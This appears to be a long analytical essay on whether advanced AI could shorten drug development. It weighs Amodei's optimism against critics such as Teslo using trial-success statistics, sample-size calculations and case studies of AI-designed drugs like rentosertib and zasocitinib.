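Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project to make trials faster and more informative, disagreed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argued that he had confused a drug's chance of success with the time needed to measure it. A better drug is more likely to pass its trials, but researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act.

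Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Drug tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict human responses unusually well. As a result, 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent of all phase 3 trials. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are fairly rare and researchers must wait for enough of them. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

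Suppose an AI-designed bone drug needs six years of laboratory research and then a four-year trial. If AI did the research 25 times as fast but the trial still took four years, the project would take about four years and three months instead of ten years, which is only about 2.4 times as fast.

Teslo also expects slow trials to steer money away from the diseases of old age. She cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early measurements in place of survival data for blood cancers, so their trials are shorter. She argues that ageing would fare worst because a trial would have to follow many people for decades to show an effect on death rates or lasting health.

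Money may be less of an obstacle after transformative AI, because a company that was almost certain of success would fund a trial it would refuse to fund at today's odds. Osteoporosis is also a poor example, since cheap older drugs already work fairly well and a new one has to compete with them. Extra money could even shorten trials by paying for more participants. About as many fractures would occur in a one-year trial of 52,000 people as in a four-year trial of 13,000, as long as the drug works quickly. The larger trial would still miss side effects that take years to appear.

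Some trials of ageing treatments would not need decades either. About 5.3 percent of 80-year-old Americans die within a year. If a treatment halved that risk from the start, researchers could expect about 130 deaths among 5,000 treated 80-year-olds and 265 among 5,000 untreated ones after one year. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. A one-year trial could not show whether the benefit lasts, or what the treatment does for someone who starts it at 40.

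Teslo's most important point may be that trials also produce discoveries. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to people. She argues that AI will need much more human data to design drugs that almost always work, and that those data can be collected only as fast as trials are run.

*Clinic-in-the-Loop* (Teslo, 2026) gives the history of CAR-T therapy as an example. The first versions, which entered human testing in the mid-2000s, killed cancer cells in the laboratory but soon faded inside patients. Small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, helped researchers find out that the cells received a signal to attack but lacked the second signal that immune cells need to keep working. In 2011 a group at the University of Pennsylvania described a patient whose cells had both signals. The cells multiplied more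 than a thousandfold, and the researchers wrote that they had not expected such a low dose to have a visible effect on the cancer. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017.

A better reasoner might have saved some of those years. Immunologists had known about the second signal for decades, so a researcher who knew the literature perfectly could have built it into the first version. It is less clear that such a researcher could have predicted the size of the effect, since even the people who designed the cells learned it only by treating a patient.

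### Simulated cells and parallel trials

Amodei thinks AI could reduce the need for repeated human trials by developing animal tests, cell cultures or simulations that predict human responses more accurately. Biologists at several institutes are already trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model they could experiment on instead of a living cell. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left such replacements out of their model, so a good virtual cell could make research faster than they estimate.

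In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), Niko McCarty argues that nobody can build a computer model of a cell by computation alone. Biologists cannot predict whether a given plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to test it. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet the function of hundreds of its genes is unknown. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest appeared entirely normal. Most methods measure a cell at a single moment, so they don't show how it changes. McCarty concludes that scientists first need far better measurements, which depend on slow experiments. Human cells divide about once a day, and the routine step of copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week.

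Some of these delays could shrink. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*, and could replace it in some experiments. Cheaper DNA would let scientists test more ideas. Its price fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Automating experiments may be harder. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. Rodriques argued that a robot replacing the humans would have to notice unexpected things, such as an oily film in a dish.

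Transformative AI could probably learn to notice the film, and thousands of robots could gather data for a virtual cell at the same time. But a virtual cell is still far from a virtual patient. Alzheimer's disease, for example, develops over decades and involves many kinds of cell as well as the brain's blood supply. Regulators would also want proof that a simulation predicts what happens in people. Researchers could get that proof quickly for familiar kinds of drug by testing the simulation's predictions against old trials whose results were not used to build it, but there are hardly any old trials of drugs that slow human ageing.

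Simulation could help in a more limited way within trials. *AI and innovation in clinical trials* (2025) discusses trial designs that researchers can adjust as results come in, and "digital twins", computer models of individual patients. Researchers can use a twin to estimate how a patient would have fared without the drug, so fewer people need to take a placebo. That makes recruitment easier, but patients who take the drug still need to be followed for just as long.

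Running trials in parallel would save more time. If ten designs for a cell therapy look promising, researchers can test them in ten small trials at once and find the best in one round instead of up to ten. This doesn't work when researchers can't think of the right design until they have seen an earlier one fail. The number of successive rounds then matters as much as the length of each. Amodei assumes "a few tries" of about a year each, and three of those fit easily into his 5 to 10 years, but three rounds of four years each would take 12.

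### Whether institutions would keep up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy, because companies must first turn AI methods into products and people must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. During testing it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to help predict the illness.

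In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that reorganising work and dealing with regulation slow AI's economic impact. The comparison with electricity fits laboratories and drug companies, which would have to reorganise before they gained most of the benefit. It fits patients less well, because a doctor can prescribe an AI-designed pill like any other. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, so they disagree with Amodei partly about what AI will become, rather than what it could do for medicine.

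Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments applies however capable AI becomes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to collect data. Safety limits drug trials in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people for the sake of AI development.

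Amodei suggests that AI could help reform the system, for instance by improving how trials work or helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Teslo agrees that AI can draft applications, choose trial sites and match patients to trials, but she thinks large savings require political decisions. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026), she compares medicine to housing, which is more expensive than ever although builders have had the technology to improve it for decades. When she explained this to an employee of an AI company, he answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". That prediction is a weak basis for a forecast, because an AI that could talk governments into changing their safety rules would give them good reason to distrust its advice, and people who lose from a reform may oppose it however good the argument is.

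Reform is possible without superhuman persuasion. In Australia, researchers can start most early trials once they have ethics committee approval and have notified the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that sites there start treating patients about twice as quickly as in the United States. But change can also be very slow. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames an opaque approval process, a lack of funding for work that would benefit every company, and trial data scattered among many owners. AI could have done the analysis far more quickly, but only after those owners agreed to share the data.

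## The record of drug development: failure rates, trial length and cost

About one in fifteen drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and getting there typically takes about ten years. As Teslo argued, better drugs would raise the success rate without necessarily shortening the trials.

### How often drugs fail

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analyses 10,954 programmes from a database run by Citeline, a company that sells information on drug development. A programme is an attempt to get one drug approved for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times. The table compares its results with those of two similar earlier analyses, using the phase-by-phase figures collected in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

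| Share of programmes that moved on | 2003–2011 | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From phase 1 | 64% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| From phase 2 | 32% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| From phase 3 | 60% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| From regulatory review | 83% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Likelihood of approval | 10.4% | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The likelihood of approval is the product of the four rates above it. For the latest period, 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067.

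Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, but phase 1 accounts for most of the decline. The phase 1 success rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to below 40 percent in 2021–2023. Chancellor's explanation is that companies used to treat phase 1 as a safety check on healthy volunteers, whereas they now often enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit and drop weak drugs sooner. This can't fully explain the fall, because catching the same failures earlier should have raised success rates in phases 2 and 3, but those rates fell slightly. Chancellor also suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs, and that new ones must compete with a growing number of good treatments.

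The database counts every abandoned programme as a failure, whatever the reason. Companies often abandon a drug because they don't expect to sell enough of it, for example because of competition. The share of drugs that work is therefore higher than 6.7 percent, although nobody knows by how much.

The likelihood of approval also varies widely between diseases. It is 19.1 percent for drugs for blood disorders, 14.8 percent for metabolic diseases, 6.0 percent for heart and circulatory disease, 5.3 percent for diseases of the brain and nerves, and 4.7 percent for cancer. Heart disease, stroke and cancer cause half of all deaths, so the drugs that would do most to reduce natural death have been less likely than average to be approved.

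Schuhmacher and colleagues arrived at a much higher success rate by counting differently. They count a drug that fails against three diseases and succeeds against a fourth as one success, whereas Chancellor's count treats it as one success and three failures. The 18 large companies in their study tested 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022 and received 274 FDA approvals, an overall success rate of 13.1 percent. The companies' individual rates averaged 14.3 percent and ranged from 8.1 percent at AbbVie to 22.8 percent at Amgen.

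Large companies may also have better odds because they get about 65 percent of their new drugs from outside, mostly from small biotech firms, and can choose those that already look promising. But the method counts drugs still in trials in 2022 as failures, which lowers the result. A reasonable starting estimate is about 14 percent for the chance that a molecule will ever become a medicine, and about 7 percent for the chance that it will treat a particular disease.

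The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, uses another method, which combines the success rates of all the phases that ended in a given year. Its *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a figure of 10.8 percent for 2023. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025, although small companies' AI-enabled drugs did unusually well in phase 1. Between 86 and 93 percent of drugs still fail, depending on the method.

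### Rising costs and Eroom's law

The estimated cost of a successful drug includes the cost of failures, so estimates vary a great deal. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two of the best known. One used public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and found a median cost of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion. The other used confidential data on 106 drugs from ten large companies and found a cost of about $2.8 billion. Large companies probably spend more on each trial, and the second study also assumed a higher failure rate. Drugs for rare diseases, including most genetic ones, may be much cheaper to develop. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an estimate that developing them costs about 23 percent as much as developing other drugs, and regulators often accept smaller trials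 for them.

The cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Researchers call this Eroom's law. The name reverses the "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

The tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year after the 1980s and 1990s, and that reading DNA became over a billion times faster. They argue that this did not make drugs cheaper because the tests researchers use to choose drugs often predict poorly what will happen in patients, and making a poor test faster does not help much.

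Suppose 100 molecules in a collection of 100,000 would make good drugs. A laboratory test passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, so researchers get 80 good molecules and 9,990 bad ones. If they test a million molecules instead, they get ten times as many of both, and a molecule that passes is no more likely to work. But if a better test passes only 1 percent of the bad ones, the original collection yields 80 good molecules and 999 bad ones. The chance that a molecule that passes will work rises from about 1 in 126 to 1 in 13.

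Scannell and Bosley built a more general model, in which researchers can also raise the pass mark when they have more molecules to choose from. They measure a test's quality by the correlation between its results and the results in patients, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Raising the correlation by 0.1 could be worth as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. They also suggest that once an animal test predicts human results well, companies use it to find effective drugs, the disease becomes less of a problem, and research moves on to diseases with worse tests. This hypothesis would explain why drugs fail more often now than in the 1970s.

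If Scannell and Bosley are right, an AI could avoid repeating the disappointment of the 1990s by predicting which drugs work in people, but not by merely producing more candidate drugs. Amodei expects progress in prediction, and its size depends on how much can be learned about human disease without testing drugs on patients.

Eroom's law has eased since about 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) argued in *Breaking Eroom's Law*. The FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. The agency approved 46 in 2025. The likelihood of approval kept falling, so the increase seems to have come mainly from companies testing more candidates rather than choosing better ones.

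### Drug targets with genetic support

Human genetics offers one proven way to choose better drug targets. For example, people who inherit a weakened version of the *PCSK9* gene have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. Researchers inferred that a drug blocking the protein this gene encodes would probably protect other people too. They did not have to rely only on animal studies, because these people had lived with the weakened gene all their lives.

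*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared the success rates of drug programmes with and without genetic evidence linking their target to the disease. It checked 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease, from programmes added to a commercial database since 2000, against 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. About 7 percent of the combinations had genetic support, meaning that variants of the target's gene were linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from phase 1 to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from inherited diseases, many of which are caused by a fault in a single gene. The advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, where drugs usually fail because they don't work.

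Researchers discovered most of this genetic evidence after the drug programmes began, so it might not predict which drugs will succeed. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that older evidence did predict later successes for diseases caused by single genes. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the main analysis and got almost the same ratio, 2.63. The ratio fell to 1.52 when they used a much broader set of trial records pooled from public sources. It fell partly because 36 percent of combinations in the pooled records count as successes, up from 14 percent, which leaves less room for genetic support to make a difference. An advantage of about 2.6 therefore looks sound for carefully curated data, but the ratio depends on the data used.

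If the average success rate is Citeline's, a ratio of 2.6 implies that about 16 percent of programmes with genetic support succeed, compared with 6 percent of the others. With the stronger evidence from inherited diseases, the figure would be about 23 percent, so most drugs would fail even when their targets were chosen by the best-established method.

AI would have plenty of unused genetic evidence to work with. Only 4.8 percent of the combinations of drug target and disease now in trials have genetic support, and Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested just 1.1 percent of the supported combinations in people. Many of the supported combinations will not yield a drug, however. Before 2020, large surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only one of these, without other support, was the target of a marketed drug. Some proteins are also very hard to reach with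 any known kind of drug.

On average, drugs inspired by genetic evidence entered their first trial 13 years after the genetic discovery and were approved 21 years after it. Better reasoning could have shortened the first 13 years considerably. Tests in people took up most of the remaining eight or so years.

### Where the ten years go

Citeline's 2021 edition put the average time from the start of phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a similar figure, a median of 10 years in 2025. The median had fallen to 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 before returning to its 2022 peak, as an IQVIA executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). These figures cover only drugs that were approved. A drug that fails in phase 2 takes less time, but its developers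 may then have to start again with another one.

Finding patients takes up a large part of the decade of drug development. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Some of the increase came from cancer trials making up more of the total rather than from worse recruitment, and cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could search medical records for suitable patients almost instantly, but those patients must still live near a clinic, agree to take part and not already be in a rival trial. Rare diseases may have only a few hundred patients in the world.

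Companies also spend time between trials analysing results, raising money and deciding whether to continue. These gaps totalled 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. They grew by three months in 2025. IQVIA sells services meant to reduce such delays, so it has a reason to stress them. Still, the gaps are a plausible target for AI because nothing biological happens during them. A company that trusted an AI's analysis could plan the next trial before the current one ended.

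Companies can also merge phases. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* models a combined phase 2 and 3 trial that takes 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for the usual sequence. The model is based on a real trial in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, in which several drugs are tested at the same clinics. About 160 people took part in the test of each drug. Researchers followed them for six months, which was enough to look for an effect because ALS gets worse quickly. In osteoporosis, merging the phases would remove the gap between them, but the trial would still need years of follow-up.

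### A programme with a much faster laboratory

A drug also needs time before its first human trial. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time from discovery to a candidate ready for final preclinical tests at five to six years or more. Suppose a programme spends 5 years in the laboratory and 10.5 in trials and review, 15.5 in all. If AI made the first part 25 times as fast, the total would be:

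5/25 + 10.5 = 10.7 years

The laboratory work would shrink to about ten weeks, but the whole programme would be only 1.45 times as fast. Eliminating the laboratory work entirely would raise this to 1.48. The large savings have to come from the human trials, as the table shows.

| Change to the programme | Laboratory | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10.5 years | 15.5 years | – |
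| Laboratory 25 times as fast | 0.2 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 1.45 times |
| The same, with no gaps between trials | 0.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 1.7 times |
| The same laboratory, with phases 2 and 3 merged as in the ALS model | 0.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 times |
| Tenfold speed-up of the whole programme | 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 10 times |

Ten weeks is optimistic for the laboratory work because it leaves little time for delayed harm to appear in test animals. But doubling or tripling that time would hardly change the totals. Trials and review would have to take 16 months for a single drug to reach the market ten times as fast. Amodei's estimate is even shorter, at about a year from start to finish.

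AI could greatly raise the success rate without changing any of these times. If the likelihood of approval rose from 6.7 to 50 percent, the same number of candidates would produce about 7.5 times as many approved drugs. The FDA might then approve about 340 new drugs a year instead of 46. This would require a success rate of about 82 percent in each phase, which osteoporosis trials already achieve in phase 3. But if trials kept their present length, most of the increase would arrive about a decade after the better candidates entered phase 1. The cost per approved drug would also fall, but by less than 7.5-fold, because more drugs would reach the expensive late trials.

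A higher success rate could still bring a cure sooner to people with an untreatable disease, who often have to wait for another round of trials after a failure. If companies test four drugs at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 24 percent when each has a 6.7 percent chance, and 94 percent when each has a 50 percent chance. This assumes that the drugs fail independently, which is too optimistic when they all rest on the same theory of the disease. Even so, better drugs could turn several rounds of trials into one. For diseases with a long history of failure, that might save more time than shortening any single trial.

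### Do drugs that work well have faster trials?

Amodei attributes the ten-year record to mediocre drugs, arguing that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that plainly worked would need much less testing.

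Statisticians can check the first part of this claim with a standard formula for trials that compare death rates. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses it to plan a heart failure trial. When half the participants take the drug, the number of deaths researchers need to observe is:

deaths needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The formula depends on the number of deaths rather than participants, because survivors provide little information about which group dies faster.

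The last two columns of the table convert the number of deaths into the number of participants needed for a one-year trial, assuming the drug works from the first day. One column is for seriously ill patients, 10 percent of whom would die within a year without the drug. The other is for typical 50-year-old Americans, about 0.4 percent of whom would die in that time.

| Hazard ratio | Cut in death rate | Deaths needed | Participants, seriously ill | Participants, aged 50 |
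|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | about 630 | 7,000 | 175,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 65 | 860 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 80% | about 12 | 200 | 5,000 |

Amodei is right that drugs with larger effects can be tested faster. A trial of a drug that cuts deaths by 80 percent needs to record only about a fiftieth as many deaths to show a benefit as a trial of one that cuts them by 20 percent. Researchers could therefore enroll fewer patients, which takes less time, or end the trial sooner. Some trials already stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, as Teslo notes. For a cancer that kills most patients within a year or two, a one-year trial of a very good drug is realistic.

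A regulator, however, would not approve a drug for millions of people on the evidence of twelve deaths. The formula is only approximate at such small numbers, and it covers only the drug's benefit. Researchers also need to know its side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people. In a trial of 200, with 100 people taking the drug, the chance is under 10 percent. If the side effect is something common even without the drug, such as a heart attack, they would learn almost nothing from a single case and would need far more patients to connect it with the drug.

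Patients with a deadly cancer would reasonably accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a drug to prevent disease might not. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will use faster discovery to argue for smaller or shorter trials, which could expose patients to unresolved risks. AI might predict some of these harms from a drug's chemistry, but patients differ in age, genes, other illnesses and medicines in ways researchers do not fully understand.

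The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's own example, show that a trial can be fast and that its size may depend little on how many people are needed to demonstrate a benefit. The vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of human trials to emergency authorisation, according to *Global Trends in R&D (2021)*. The median for vaccines approved in the previous five years was nine years and four months. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases, and by the formula, about four infections would be enough to detect an effect that strong. Their main trial counted 170 infections and enrolled more than 40,000 people, partly because nobody knew beforehand how well the vaccine would work and partly to look for side effects. It could still finish within months because the virus was infecting so many people, and an infected person usually fell ill within days.

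Most diseases of old age develop far more slowly, and a strong drug does not speed them up. If a treatment stops arteries from clogging at 50, most of the heart attacks it prevents would have happened after 65. In the first year, treated and untreated people might die at nearly the same rate, so the hazard ratio would be close to 1 even if the drug worked well. Adding participants helps only if there is some early difference to detect, and it does not reveal slow harms any sooner.

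Researchers could avoid some of this wait by testing the drug in people who are already close to a heart attack, but a drug that prevents damage may do little for people who already have it. The problem is worse for Alzheimer's disease, because the brain changes begin many years before the first symptoms. Even if a drug taken from the age of 50 prevented four fifths of cases (a lifetime hazard ratio of 0.2), researchers might have to follow people into their seventies to prove it by counting diagnoses. The trial could be shorter if regulators accepted an earlier sign, such as a brain scan or a blood test.

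## Drugs designed with AI: what human trials have shown so far

Companies have been designing drugs with AI and related software for more than a decade, and some of the drugs have been through large human trials. The software has shortened the laboratory work. It may also produce molecules that cause fewer problems in early trials, but there is little sign yet that the drugs are more likely to help patients.

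As of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. American and European regulators are reviewing it, and Patsnap Synapse's database entry *Zasocitinib* still listed no approval date on 12 November.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

A company can use AI to choose a drug's target, to design a molecule that acts on it, or to decide which disease or patients the molecule suits. In the sample of AI-enabled programmes Roland describes, the largest group used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target scientists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did both. A company that starts with a known target relies on what people already understand about the disease.

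Regulators have already approved an AI discovery, if the term includes new uses for existing drugs. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients. The FDA authorised baricitinib for COVID-19 in an emergency order in November 2020 and fully approved it in 2022. The emergency order came only nine months after the researchers' suggestion, largely because baricitinib had already passed safety trials as an arthritis drug.

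It is less clear whether zasocitinib counts as designed with AI. The software company Schrödinger and the biotech company Nimbus designed it mainly with simulations that use the physics of atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Machine learning instead finds patterns in data. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* calls the methods "physics-based", but an executive at Takeda, which now owns the drug, credited artificial intelligence in an interview with Dermatology Times.

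Which AI-designed drug reached phase 3 first also depends on the definition. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the "World's First Phase III Trial of a Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug", although zasocitinib had already succeeded in three phase 3 trials. Insilico's claim is true only if the physical simulation used to design zasocitinib does not count as generative AI.

### Better odds in phase 1 but not in phase 2

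The best comparison so far comes from the IQVIA Institute, which checked that each programme in its sample had really used AI. Roland reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher share than for other programmes at similar companies. In phase 2, the AI-enabled programmes did about as well as the others. Too few had finished phase 3 to compare. In 2024, researchers at the Boston Consulting Group and the Wellcome Trust found a similar pattern in a smaller sample, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

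Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether it harms the liver and whether it stays in the blood long enough to act. Chemists have measured these properties in thousands of compounds, so software has plenty of examples to learn from. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease. If AI-designed drugs do better only in phase 1, that suggests AI has improved the molecules but not researchers' understanding of disease.

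The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether AI could choose better targets, because most of these programmes probably didn't use it to choose them. The phase 1 result could also have other causes. A company with only one or two drugs has a strong incentive to continue after a mediocre phase 1 trial, though small companies without AI face the same pressure. Roland points out that if AI were merely getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2.

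That is a good argument, but the sample is too small to reveal a modest improvement or decline. If 30 programmes had finished phase 2 and their true success rate were 28 percent, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 44 percent by chance.

Even if the phase 1 gain is real, most programmes would still fail. Raising phase 1 success from Citeline's industry average of 47.3 percent to 75 percent, with success rates in later stages unchanged, would raise the likelihood of approval from 6.7 to 10.6 percent.

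### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease mostly of older people, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two drugs approved in 2014 slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

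*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine developed a drug for fibrosis. The company's software ranked possible drug targets using gene activity in patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and favoured ones that few people had studied in fibrosis. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

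The researchers tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. The test showed that the method could anticipate the industry's interests, which is easier than predicting which targets will help patients. Cancer researchers had also already studied TNIK, and earlier work had connected it to several processes that cause scarring.

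A second program designed molecules to fit into a pocket in TNIK. The first ones bound well, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they dissolved poorly, so chemists did further rounds of design and testing. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate. In a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the drug was then safe enough for testing to continue.

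Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the phase 2a trial, which ran at 22 sites in China from June 2023 to August 2024. The 71 patients followed one of three dosing schedules or took a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres large enough to matter to patients, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

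The result is promising but far from proof, because chance could explain it. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, and the published margins of error imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −10 to 250, which includes zero. The trial was designed mainly to test safety. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced it on 7 July 2026, and the first patient received a dose by 9 September. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy reports that 47 centres in China will take part, and that the main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year.

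Insilico Medicine expects to enrol the last patient in its Phase III trial in November 2028, have initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI usually speeds up the work before there is a drug candidate, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

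Enrolling 320 patients is due to take 26 months, longer than Insilico took to get from a target to a candidate drug. Each centre would enrol about one patient every four months. More centres could shorten enrolment, but not the 52 weeks of treatment. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico saved time in China by going straight from phase 2a to phase 3. Any company could have made that choice, and it means the large trial is based on evidence from very few patients.

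### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Nimbus began in 2009 with a plan to produce five candidate drugs in two years for $10 million. According to its chief executive, Keiper (2023), the company produced one in five years and spent $50 million, part of it on its technology and other projects.

In autumn 2011 the company began working on a drug to block TYK2, an enzyme that helps to drive inflammation. Human genetics had already linked TYK2 to autoimmune diseases, and genetic evidence of this kind more than doubles a drug's chance of success. But the drug had to avoid blocking three closely similar enzymes, because drugs that block those can cause blood clots and heart problems.

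The designers first aimed at the part of TYK2 that carries out its chemical reaction. That part is nearly identical in all four enzymes. According to Schrödinger, they scored 4,000 possible molecules by simulation and made only 46, nine of which met their requirements. One became a candidate drug. Around the same time, scientists at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb confirmed that a molecule could block TYK2 at another site, where the enzymes differ much more. Nimbus shelved its candidate and started again.

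In the second search, the team had several families of molecules that bound the new site extremely tightly within three months, and it had zasocitinib within two years. The simulations covered more than 13,000 compounds, which would have taken over five years to test in a laboratory, according to Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*. The five-year estimate comes from Schrödinger, which sells the software, and it assumes that every compound would be tested, whereas chemists without simulations would have made fewer. In November 2019, Nimbus applied to begin human trials, according to its co-founder and investor in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022).

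The phase 2b trial enrolled 259 patients and compared four doses with a placebo. After 12 weeks, psoriasis had improved by at least 75 percent in about two thirds of patients on the two highest doses and in 6 percent of those on the placebo, according to *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis*. Takeda then bought the drug for $4 billion, plus up to $2 billion more if it did well.

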